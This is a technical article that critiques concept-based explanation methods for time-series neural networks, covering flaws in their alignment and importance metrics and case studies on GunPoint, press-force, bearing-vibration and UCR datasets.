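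Suppose half the series contain a square. An even mask places 10% of its mass on the square in those series and none in the others, so its alignment with "square" is 0.05. Its alignment with "no square" is the average of 0.9 and 1, or 0.95. Averaging the two gives

$$\mathrm{sRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + 0.95) = 0.5.$$

A mask's alignments with the pattern and with its absence add up to 1, whatever the pattern's size, because any part of the mask outside the pattern lies inside its absence. This holds if the mask is never empty, ignoring the tiny $\varepsilon$.

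sIC uses only the better of the two alignments. If every concept has an even mask, that alignment is 0.95 for each of them, so with non-negative importance scores, sIC is 0.95 regardless of which concept is most important. In the three datasets where either of two shapes can appear, each shape occurs in only a quarter of the series, so sIC is 0.975. The average over all nine datasets is 0.96. In the frequency datasets, a band covers 6 of 201 frequencies, so sIC is about 0.985.

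An uninformative mask would thus score higher on sIC than every method in the study, including the HDBSCAN variant with 0.858. Masks of randomly chosen timesteps would score equally well on average. A high sIC shows only that the masks of important concepts fall mostly inside some primitive, and the primitive for the absence of a shape covers so many timesteps that almost any mask meets this condition. A method's sIC does not increase if it gives the planted shape more importance than a stretch of background.

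On local shapes, ECLAD-ts scores about 0.24 above the sRC baseline of 0.5 and CENDRe's default variant about 0.15 above it, so both locate patterns better than an even mask would. MultiVISION scores only 0.025 above the baseline. CENDRe's score of 0.510 on frequency bands is practically the same as the baseline.

The frequency masks may be informative despite that low number. Suppose one concept appears only in class 0 and places half of its mask on that class's band, while a second does the same for class 1. This would be a good result, since a band covers only 3% of the frequencies. In series that contain its band, each concept has an alignment of 0.5 with that band. It also has an alignment of 0.5 with the absence of the other band, because it lies entirely inside that absence in one class and is empty in the other. The sRC is again 0.5, so the published average can't distinguish these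 concepts from an even mask. However, the example pictures show sharp peaks in the right bands, which suggests that at least some masks are informative.

### How empty masks count

A concept's mask is empty when the concept is missing from a series, and a primitive's mask is empty when the planted shape is missing. In the printed formula, RMA is zero in both cases.

For primitives, the published results contradict this rule. Under it, in a dataset with a square in one class and only background in the other, even a perfect square concept would score 0 in half the series, so its alignment with "square" would be 0.5. A perfect background concept could reach an alignment of 1 with "no square", making the highest possible sRC 0.75. ECLAD-ts scored above this limit, between 0.813 and 0.838, on the three datasets of this type. In the datasets with either of two shapes, the limit would be 0.625,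 and ECLAD-ts again scored higher, at about 0.70.

The code must therefore treat series without the pattern differently. It may leave them out of the average for that primitive, or count two empty masks as a perfect match. The table compares the printed rule with leaving these series out, for data in which one class contains a square and the other contains only background. The perfect method has one concept for the square, which gets all the importance, and another for everything else.

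| | Series without a square count as 0 | Series without a square are left out |
|---|---|---|
| sRC, perfect method | 0.75 | 1 |
| sRC, even mask | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| sIC, perfect method | 0.50 | 1 |
| sIC, even mask | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the rule as printed, a perfect method would get a much lower sIC than an even mask. Leaving out the series fixes this but hardly changes the baseline, which stays between 0.50 and 0.53 for sRC on local shapes. On frequency bands, the baseline would be 0.50 or 0.51.

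Empty concept masks seem to count as zero. If a concept marks something in every series, its alignments with a pattern and with that pattern's absence add up to at least 1 under either rule, so its sRC can't be lower than 0.5. But MultiVISION averages about 0.45 on the three datasets with a different shape in each class, and CENDRe's default variant averages 0.49 on two frequency datasets, which empty masks can explain. Counting them as zero penalizes class-specific concepts, because a concept that correctly disappears in one class loses alignment with the absence of every pattern.

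### Why ECLAD-ts lost its lead on importance

ECLAD-ts had the highest importance correctness in the 2025 study and the lowest in the 2026 study, although the later study didn't report any change to the method. The two studies used different scores, data and numbers of concepts, and the later one left out ConceptSHAP and the original ECLAD.

The change from IC to sIC helps explain why MultiVISION moved ahead. On SyntheticL4, none of its concepts passed the alignment threshold, so it had no aligned concepts to raise its IC. sIC has no threshold, and MultiVISION's broad segments raise it because they fall largely inside the absence masks. If MultiVISION again measured a concept's importance by its frequency within a class, it also gave most weight to concepts that are rarely empty, which would raise sIC further.

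The choice of $K$ also matters because more concepts give each primitive more chances of a good match, which tends to raise sRC. But sIC averages over all concepts, including fragments that appear in only a few series, so choosing the $K$ with the highest sRC may lower sIC. CENDRe's k-means variant illustrates this. It uses CENDRe's masks and importance scores but chooses $K$ in the same way as ECLAD-ts. Its sIC is 0.134 below the default variant and 0.102 above ECLAD-ts. The two CENDRe variants differ only in how they form concepts and choose $K$, and this difference accounts for more than half of the total gap of 0.236 between default CENDRe and ECLAD-ts.

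The remaining 0.102 comes from the masks and importance scores, and the signs of the scores may account for much of it. CENDRe's overall importance scores are never negative, but those of ECLAD-ts can be. The CENDRe paper doesn't explain whether it used the absolute values of the ECLAD-ts scores. If it didn't, every negative score lowered sIC, even for a concept that matches its primitive perfectly.

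The same signs could have raised IC in the earlier study. Suppose ECLAD-ts finds an aligned concept with a score of 1 and a best RMA alignment of 0.9, and an unaligned concept with a score of −0.5 and a best RMA alignment of 0.6.

| | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| IC | 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| sIC | (0.9 − 0.3)/1.5 = 0.4 | (0.9 + 0.3)/1.5 = 0.8 |

With signed scores, the negative concept raises IC and lowers sIC, so the same extraction could rank very differently on the two metrics. This also casts doubt on part of the 2025 result, in which Holzapfel and colleagues took ECLAD-ts's higher IC compared with ECLAD as proof that their new importance score was better. On single-channel series, the main change they describe is that ECLAD-ts keeps the score's sign, so the improvement could come from how IC is calculated.

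A few negative scores could be enough to produce the 2026 figure. If every concept had an alignment of 0.8 and negative scores made up 15% of the total absolute importance, sIC would be 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.56, close to the reported 0.556. The large spread of ECLAD-ts's results also fits this explanation. Its standard deviation reaches 0.305 on one dataset, while the default and HDBSCAN variants stay at or below 0.140. But the spread could have other causes, such as gradients that nearly cancel within a mask, and only the code or the individual scores would show which explanation is right.

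The same group wrote both papers, designed the planted patterns and the metrics, and ran the competing methods. An independent group could rerun the comparison with the public CENDRe code and absolute importance scores for every method. Reporting alignment with planted patterns separately from alignment with their absence would be most informative. An even mask would then score only 0.10 on shapes and 0.03 on frequency bands in series that contain the pattern, leaving far more room to distinguish good masks from bad ones.

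## Reading concepts from real sensor data

To interpret concepts from real recordings, an engineer has to look at the marked stretches, work out what they contain, and compare this with what experts know about the task.

### How to read a concept report

In the ECLAD-ts paper, Holzapfel and colleagues present their results as a grid. Each row is a concept, with its importance score on the left, and each column is a recording, with its true and predicted class at the top. Highlighted stretches of the curve mark where the concept occurs. The grid for one dataset has an extra column for a misclassified recording. CENDRe's reports add a second grid for the frequency masks and a plot that combines each concept's frequencies over many recordings.

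The table below is an invented report for GunPoint. Its cells list the marked timesteps, and it leaves out the remaining concepts.

| Concept | Score | Gun, predicted gun | No gun, predicted no gun | No gun, predicted gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 25–40 | – | 28–39 |
| B | 0.70 | – | 112–125 | – |
| C | 0.05 | 50–100 | 52–98 | 51–99 |

The rows show that concept A occurs just before the plateau, where the gun recordings have their extra lift, and concept B occurs where the arm comes down and overshoots. Concept C covers the plateau in every recording and has a score near zero, so the network encodes the plateau but probably makes little use of it.

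The last column shows a mistake. It contains A but not B, as if the network had detected a lift but no overshoot. The engineer should look at the curve itself, because the actor may really have lifted the hand, the label may be wrong, or the network may confuse some other movement with a lift.

The prediction and the masks both come from the network's activations, so a recording misclassified as a gun draw will usually contain gun-draw concepts. In an error column, the presence of these concepts is therefore less informative than their position in the recording. A grid shows only a handful of recordings, so the engineer should count how often each concept occurs in each class, including among correctly classified recordings.

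### GunPoint in three studies

Holzapfel and colleagues have extracted concepts from GunPoint networks three times:

| | 2024 trial | ECLAD-ts | CENDRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | InceptionTime, 20 modules | InceptionTime, 10 modules | InceptionTime, 10 modules |
| Accuracy | 97.5% (validation) | 96.6% (validation) | 100% (test) |
| Number of concepts | 10, set by the user | Chosen by eye from five settings | 4, set by silhouette |
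| Main patterns | Curve directly after the main peak | Extra lift and overshoot | Rise and fall of the hand |

All three concept studies find important patterns on either side of the plateau. The class activation maps in the 2018 review highlighted the same regions, which supports this finding because other researchers produced them with a different method. The three concept studies are less independent of one another, since they share a research group, a network family and a kind of descriptor.

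They agree less on what the patterns are. The ECLAD-ts paper identifies the lift and the overshoot, but both features were already known from earlier work, and the number of concepts was chosen by visual inspection. In the 2024 trial, Holzapfel and colleagues describe the top concept as a smooth curve that contributes strongly to the positive class, but they don't specify whether "positive" means gun or no gun. The curve may be a descent without an overshoot if it means gun, or part of the overshoot itself if it means no gun.

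CENDRe's concepts are broader. In one class, two concepts cover the rising edge, at about 1 to 2 seconds, and a third covers the falling edge, at about 3 to 4 seconds. In the other class, the fourth concept covers both edges. Holzapfel and colleagues write that the extraction separates the draw from the return, and that this distinction defines the two motions. But actors raise and lower the hand in both classes, so separating these movements doesn't distinguish a gun from a finger. The edges belong to different concepts in the two classes, which is stronger evidence. It suggests that the network encodes a difference in how the hand rises or falls, but not that the difference is the lift or the overshoot.

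None of CENDRe's four masks marks the plateau, but the clustering may still have included plateau timesteps in a concept, because the input values that affect a concept's presence can lie on the edges. With ECLAD-ts, some mask would have to include the plateau, so the two methods' masks can differ even if the networks encode the plateau in the same way.

The accuracies differ by only a few recordings. GunPoint has 200, and if the 2024 trial held out a fifth of them for validation, an accuracy of 97.5% means one error in 40, which fits the single false positive discussed in the abstract. The missing second and third concepts may explain that mistake, but one recording can't show what usually causes this network's errors.

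### Press forces and the speed of the press

In the GunPoint data, people already know which features separate the classes. The P2S dataset is closer to an industrial application. According to the dataset's page, *Production Press Sensor Data (P2S)*, the data are recordings of the internal forces in a press that stamps, deep-draws and bends sheet metal, and the task is to detect faulty parts.

Holzapfel and colleagues trained an InceptionTime network that reached 99.7% validation accuracy on P2S. Experts consider the most important part of the curve to be the beginning and end of the slopes before the dip in the middle. ECLAD-ts found separate concepts for the background, the dip and one type of slope, and gave a very high score to the slopes of class 1. ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION mostly marked the background. In a misclassified class 0 recording, the concept for class 1 slopes appeared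 on the slope. Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that the network confused the two types of slope.

That explanation is plausible. The engineer could check it with a substitution test, by replacing the slope with one from a correctly classified class 0 recording and seeing whether the prediction changes.

A more serious question is whether the slopes indicate a faulty part or only the speed of the press. *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced P2S because the data contain a natural shortcut. The recordings include normal and defective production at 80 and 225 strokes per minute. Parts of the curve change with the stroke rate, and Kraus and colleagues marked them as confounding, meaning that they correlate with the label but are irrelevant to the task. This appears to be the sheet-metal case from the survey of shortcuts.

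A stroke takes 0.75 seconds at 80 strokes per minute and 0.27 seconds at 225. If the sensor records at a constant rate, the same change in force spans about a third as many timesteps at the higher speed, so its slope is steeper. A concept for "class 1 slopes" could then partly represent "fast press". High validation accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the validation recordings may contain the same correlation between speed and faults as the training recordings.

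The ECLAD-ts paper mentions the different speeds but doesn't compare the concept masks with the marked confounders. That comparison would be a rare chance to test an extraction method on real data with annotated shortcuts. A user could also count the recordings that contain the slope concept, separately for normal and faulty parts at each speed. If the concept appears in almost all recordings at one speed and few at the other, regardless of whether the part is faulty, it's probably a speed cue.

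Finding a shortcut doesn't remove it. Kraus and colleagues developed a method called RioT (short for Right on Time) that retrains the network with feedback from an expert. The expert marks the confounded timesteps with a mask $a(x)$, which is 1 where the network should ignore the signal and 0 elsewhere. With attributions $e(x)$, which measure how much each timestep influences the prediction, the training loss becomes

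$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_t \big(e_t(x)\,a_t(x)\big)^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of recordings and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the feedback. An attribution of 0.5 at a marked timestep adds 0.25 to that recording's penalty, while attributions elsewhere add nothing. The attributions come from a variant of Integrated Gradients. For shortcuts that have no fixed place in time, such as a constant hum, RioT applies the same penalty to the Fourier transform of the attributions.

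Kraus and colleagues note that the same mask can often be used for many recordings because confounders tend to occur systematically. Concept masks could extend this approach to cues whose position changes, but neither the ECLAD-ts paper nor the CENDRe paper tests this. A mask that covers part of the real evidence would train the network to ignore that evidence.

### Vibration bands in bearings

Experts usually analyze machine vibrations by frequency, so the frequency masks matter more here. Holzapfel and colleagues applied CENDRe to an InceptionTime network trained on the CWRU bearing dataset, which has one healthy class and three fault locations. Two accelerometers, one at the drive end of the motor and one at the fan end, record 12,000 values per second, and the network receives windows of 2,048 timesteps.

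The extracted concepts mostly separate by class. Concept 0 has a sharp peak at about 2,000 Hz in the drive-end channel and weaker activity at about 250 and 1,000 Hz in the fan-end channel. Concepts 2 and 3 mark weaker bands at about 800 to 1,000 Hz, one in each channel.

The paper's introduction claims that the bands "include the characteristic fault frequencies experts use to identify each fault type". It doesn't list those frequencies, but the standard formulas give them. When a ball rolls over a damaged spot, it causes a small impact. For a bearing with $n$ balls of diameter $d$ on a circle of diameter $D$, whose shaft turns $f_r$ times per second, the impact rates for damage on the outer and inner ring are

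$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r\left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\right).$$

The drive-end bearing is usually listed as having nine balls, each 0.3126 inches in diameter, on a circle 1.537 inches in diameter. At 1,797 revolutions per minute, $f_r$ is 29.95 Hz, so the rates are 107 Hz for the outer ring and 162 Hz for the inner ring. Even the lowest reported band, at about 250 Hz, is above both.

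The bands are more likely to be structural resonances. Each impact makes the metal vibrate at its natural frequencies, which depend on the structure. The impact rate reveals which part is damaged, so engineers often filter the signal around a resonance and measure how often its strength rises and falls, a technique called envelope analysis. The paper's abstract is more accurate than its introduction because it only places the bands in regions that experts commonly inspect for fault diagnosis.

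The missing fault frequencies don't show that the network ignores the impact rate. Suppose a resonance at 2,000 Hz grows louder and softer 107 times per second. Then

$$(1 + \cos 2\pi 107t)\cos 2\pi 2000t = \cos 2\pi 2000t + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\pi 1893t + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\pi 2107t.$$

The signal contains waves at 1,893, 2,000 and 2,107 Hz but none at 107 Hz, the rate at which the impacts repeat. CENDRe's frequency mask is zero wherever the signal has no power, so it can't mark 107 Hz here even if the network measures the rhythm of the impacts. A convolutional network could measure it, because the ReLU cuts off the negative half of the oscillation and a later filter can average the rest into a curve of the loudness. Impacts at 107 Hz are 112 timesteps apart, so the receptive field of 343 timesteps at the deepest probe layer covers about three of them.

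An engineer can look for this rhythm in the side peaks around a resonance. In CWRU, the frequencies in the mask are 5.9 Hz apart, so side peaks 107 Hz apart would remain visible after CENDRe's smoothing over five positions. The engineer can also create test signals with the same ringing but different intervals between impacts. If the predicted fault location changes with the interval, the network uses the impact rate.

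The second bearing dataset, from Paderborn University, covers healthy bearings and bearings with inner-ring or outer-ring damage. One vibration sensor records 64,000 values per second. Holzapfel and colleagues extracted three concepts from each of two networks, both of which reached 100% validation accuracy. Across the six concepts, they identified four frequency bands, at about 0.6 to 1.3, 2, 3.4 and 10 kHz.

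| Concept | InceptionTime | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strongest at 0.6 kHz, with similar strength at 2 and 3.4 kHz | Strongest at 3.4 kHz, nearly as strong at 0.6 and 1.3 kHz |
| 1 | Peak at 1.3 kHz, weak at 2 and 3.4 kHz | Sharp peak at 1.3 kHz, about twice as high as any peak in the other concepts |
| 2 | Peak at 1.3 kHz, weak at 2 and 3.4 kHz | Similar peaks at 0.6 and 1.3 kHz, weaker at 3.4 kHz |

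Both networks also have concepts with a peak near 10 kHz. Holzapfel and colleagues state that the two architectures recover the same four bands, although they don't mention 2 kHz when describing the DenseNet121 concepts. They take the agreement as evidence that CENDRe's results on real signals don't depend on the architecture.

Some of this agreement could come from the recordings. The frequency mask multiplies the network's sensitivity by the strength of the signal, so strong frequencies tend to stand out in any network's mask. To check this, a user could compare the masks with the average spectrum of the recordings and repeat the extraction on an untrained network. Bands that appear only after training would be much better evidence of what the network learned. The agreement is also based on just one seed per architecture.

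The time masks for the Paderborn data may be more informative about the type of fault. Holzapfel and colleagues report that these masks follow the periodic structure of the impacts. An engineer could measure the interval between marks, convert it to a rate, and compare that with the rates expected for inner-ring and outer-ring damage.

Both bearing datasets could also contain a shortcut. The paper describes an 80/20 split into training and validation data but doesn't mention whether it keeps windows from the same bearing together. Neighbouring CWRU windows even overlap by half. If windows from one bearing are in both parts, a network can score well by recognising that bearing's sound. A concept that occurs in only one class might then represent an individual bearing instead of a type of damage.

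### Steps that look like frequencies

Holzapfel and colleagues also applied CENDRe to GunPoint and four other datasets from the UCR archive. The results for the other four vary considerably:

| Dataset | Task | Network and test accuracy | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | Normal heartbeat or heart attack | DenseNet121, 91.67% | 4, covering successive parts of the beat |
| FordA | Symptom in engine noise | InceptionTime, 92.48% | 2, one for loud bursts and one for the remaining oscillation |
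| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | Robot walking on cement or carpet | DenseNet121, 97.50% | 2, one for each class, spread over the whole recording |
| Wafer | Normal or abnormal silicon wafer processing | ResNet18, 100% | 5, four for stages of the process and one for the whole recording in one class |

The ECG200 concepts are easiest to relate to the curve. The two most important ones mark the main downward deflection and the plateau after it, and their scores have opposite signs. For the robot, both concepts have a peak near 8 Hz, in the range of its steps, so that peak can't explain the difference between the surfaces. One concept has a second sharp peak near 14 Hz, and the other extends to about 30 Hz.

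In the Wafer data, one concept covers the abrupt changes at the start of the process. Its frequency mask has evenly spaced peaks across the whole frequency range. Holzapfel and colleagues attribute these peaks to the steps in the signal and warn that someone who looks only at the frequencies would misread the model.

Two sudden events are enough to produce such a comb. For example, if a series of eight values is 1 at the first and fifth timesteps and 0 elsewhere, its Fourier transform has amplitudes of 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2 at zero to four cycles per series. These regular peaks could be mistaken for a set of tones, although the series contains only two isolated spikes. The peaks are two cycles apart because the spikes are four timesteps apart in a series of eight.

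Engineers should read the time and frequency masks together. A mask that is narrow in time and wide in frequency usually indicates a sudden change, while a mask that is wide in time and narrow in frequency suggests a steady tone. The ringing after a bearing impact falls between the two, because it is brief but has a recognisable pitch.

The most important Wafer concept covers the whole recording in one class. Its length may have raised its score, since CENDRe adds up contributions over time. The baseline for accuracy on this dataset is about 88%, which a model would reach by always predicting "normal", because only about 12% of the test recordings are abnormal.

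### Who supplies the meaning

Most of these concepts have names like "concept 0". The masks show where a concept occurs, but someone still has to identify what the marked stretch shows, such as an overshoot, a resonance or a process stage. This is harder than for images, where most people can recognise a wheel or a beak. An untrained reader can't tell whether a peak at 2,000 Hz is a symptom of damage, and two experts may explain it differently.

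The ECLAD-ts paper states that complex features in time series can be hard to visualise. Neither it nor the CENDRe paper reports a user study. Holzapfel and colleagues list studies with domain experts as future work. Such a study could ask several engineers to name the same concepts independently and measure how often they agree. It could also compare how reliably engineers with and without a concept report detect a planted shortcut or predict the network's output on new recordings.

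De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that naming patterns afterwards isn't enough. They distinguish structural opacity, when people can't follow a model's calculations, from semantic opacity, when its variables don't correspond to anything experts reason about. Their example is a model that predicts machine failure from temperature. An engineer reasons about overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear, while an ordinary network calculates with unnamed activations.

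They call for semantic alignment, which requires a model's internal variables to correspond to such concepts. If $C_t$ is the expert's concept at time $t$ and $U_t$ is the model's variable for it, their condition is

$$P(U_t = C_t \mid x_{\le t}) = 1,$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the signal up to that time. For concepts that develop over time, the model's predictions of their later values must match as well. The way in which the model connects its concepts must also satisfy the expert's constraints. For example, accumulated thermal stress must never decrease. De Felice and colleagues propose to train such models with three loss terms, one for the task, one for the concepts at each timestep and one for their development over time.

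They object to post-hoc methods because the user has to connect the explanation to familiar concepts, with no guarantee that such a connection exists. They also object that the explanation is a separate model, so there is no formal guarantee that the network uses the extracted patterns.

The first objection fits ECLAD-ts and CENDRe well, since their clustering doesn't favour patterns that experts would recognise. The second applies only in part. The descriptors are the network's own activations, but the network doesn't use the cluster borders or importance scores to make its prediction. Interventions can test whether a concept affects the prediction, but they don't give a formal guarantee.

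Post-hoc methods also have an advantage when a model relies on an unknown shortcut. A model built from expert concepts contains the variables that experts thought of, and nobody would include "sound of bearing 12". Concept labels don't entirely prevent shortcuts either, because a network trained to predict thermal stress could rely on a cue that happens to accompany stress in the training data. De Felice and colleagues also discuss preserving accuracy by adding paths that bypass the named concepts, and they acknowledge that information can leak through these paths. Researchers could use concept extraction to inspect both the concept predictor and the bypass paths if they are convolutional.

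Adopting an aligned model also takes work, because its concepts need labels over time and a company that already uses a convolutional network would have to replace it. De Felice and colleagues suggest reducing the labelling work by labelling only every few timesteps or by using language models as annotators. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't test an aligned time series model against an ordinary one.

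The two approaches can support each other. De Felice and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can help find spurious correlations and that concept discovery can suggest candidates for labelling. An engineer could extract concepts from the existing network, discard those that reflect spurious correlations, name the useful ones, and train an aligned model with those names as labels.

### What a concept report should state

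Readers can judge a concept report only if they know how it was produced. Published examples often omit details that affect the interpretation.

- **The network and its probe layers.** The ECLAD-ts and CENDRe papers list the layers, but the 2024 abstract doesn't. For the UCR datasets, Holzapfel and colleagues trained three architectures each and extracted concepts from one of them. They don't explain how they chose it, so readers can't tell whether the other two would have given similar concepts.
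- **The number of concepts and how the user chose it.** A report that selects $K$ by eye should show at least one other setting. With CENDRe, it should include the silhouette values of the nearest alternatives.
- **The random seeds.** The ECLAD-ts figures for GunPoint and P2S each come from one trained network, with seeds 1 and 0. A report should also state which concepts recurred in repeated extractions.
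- **The accuracy, with the number of recordings and the share of each class.** The CENDRe paper gives no accuracy for its CWRU network. Its 91.67% for ECG200 can't come from the archive's standard test set, which has 100 recordings and therefore allows only whole percentages. The report should also describe the split and say whether it separates machines, people or production runs.
- **The masks on misclassified recordings.** The ECLAD-ts paper includes an error column for P2S but not for GunPoint, although that network also made mistakes. The CENDRe paper discusses no misclassified recordings, even though its ECG200 and FordA networks were wrong in about 8% of the test cases. If there are only a few errors, the report can show them all. Otherwise, it should show a random sample and count how often each concept occurs in correct and incorrect predictions.
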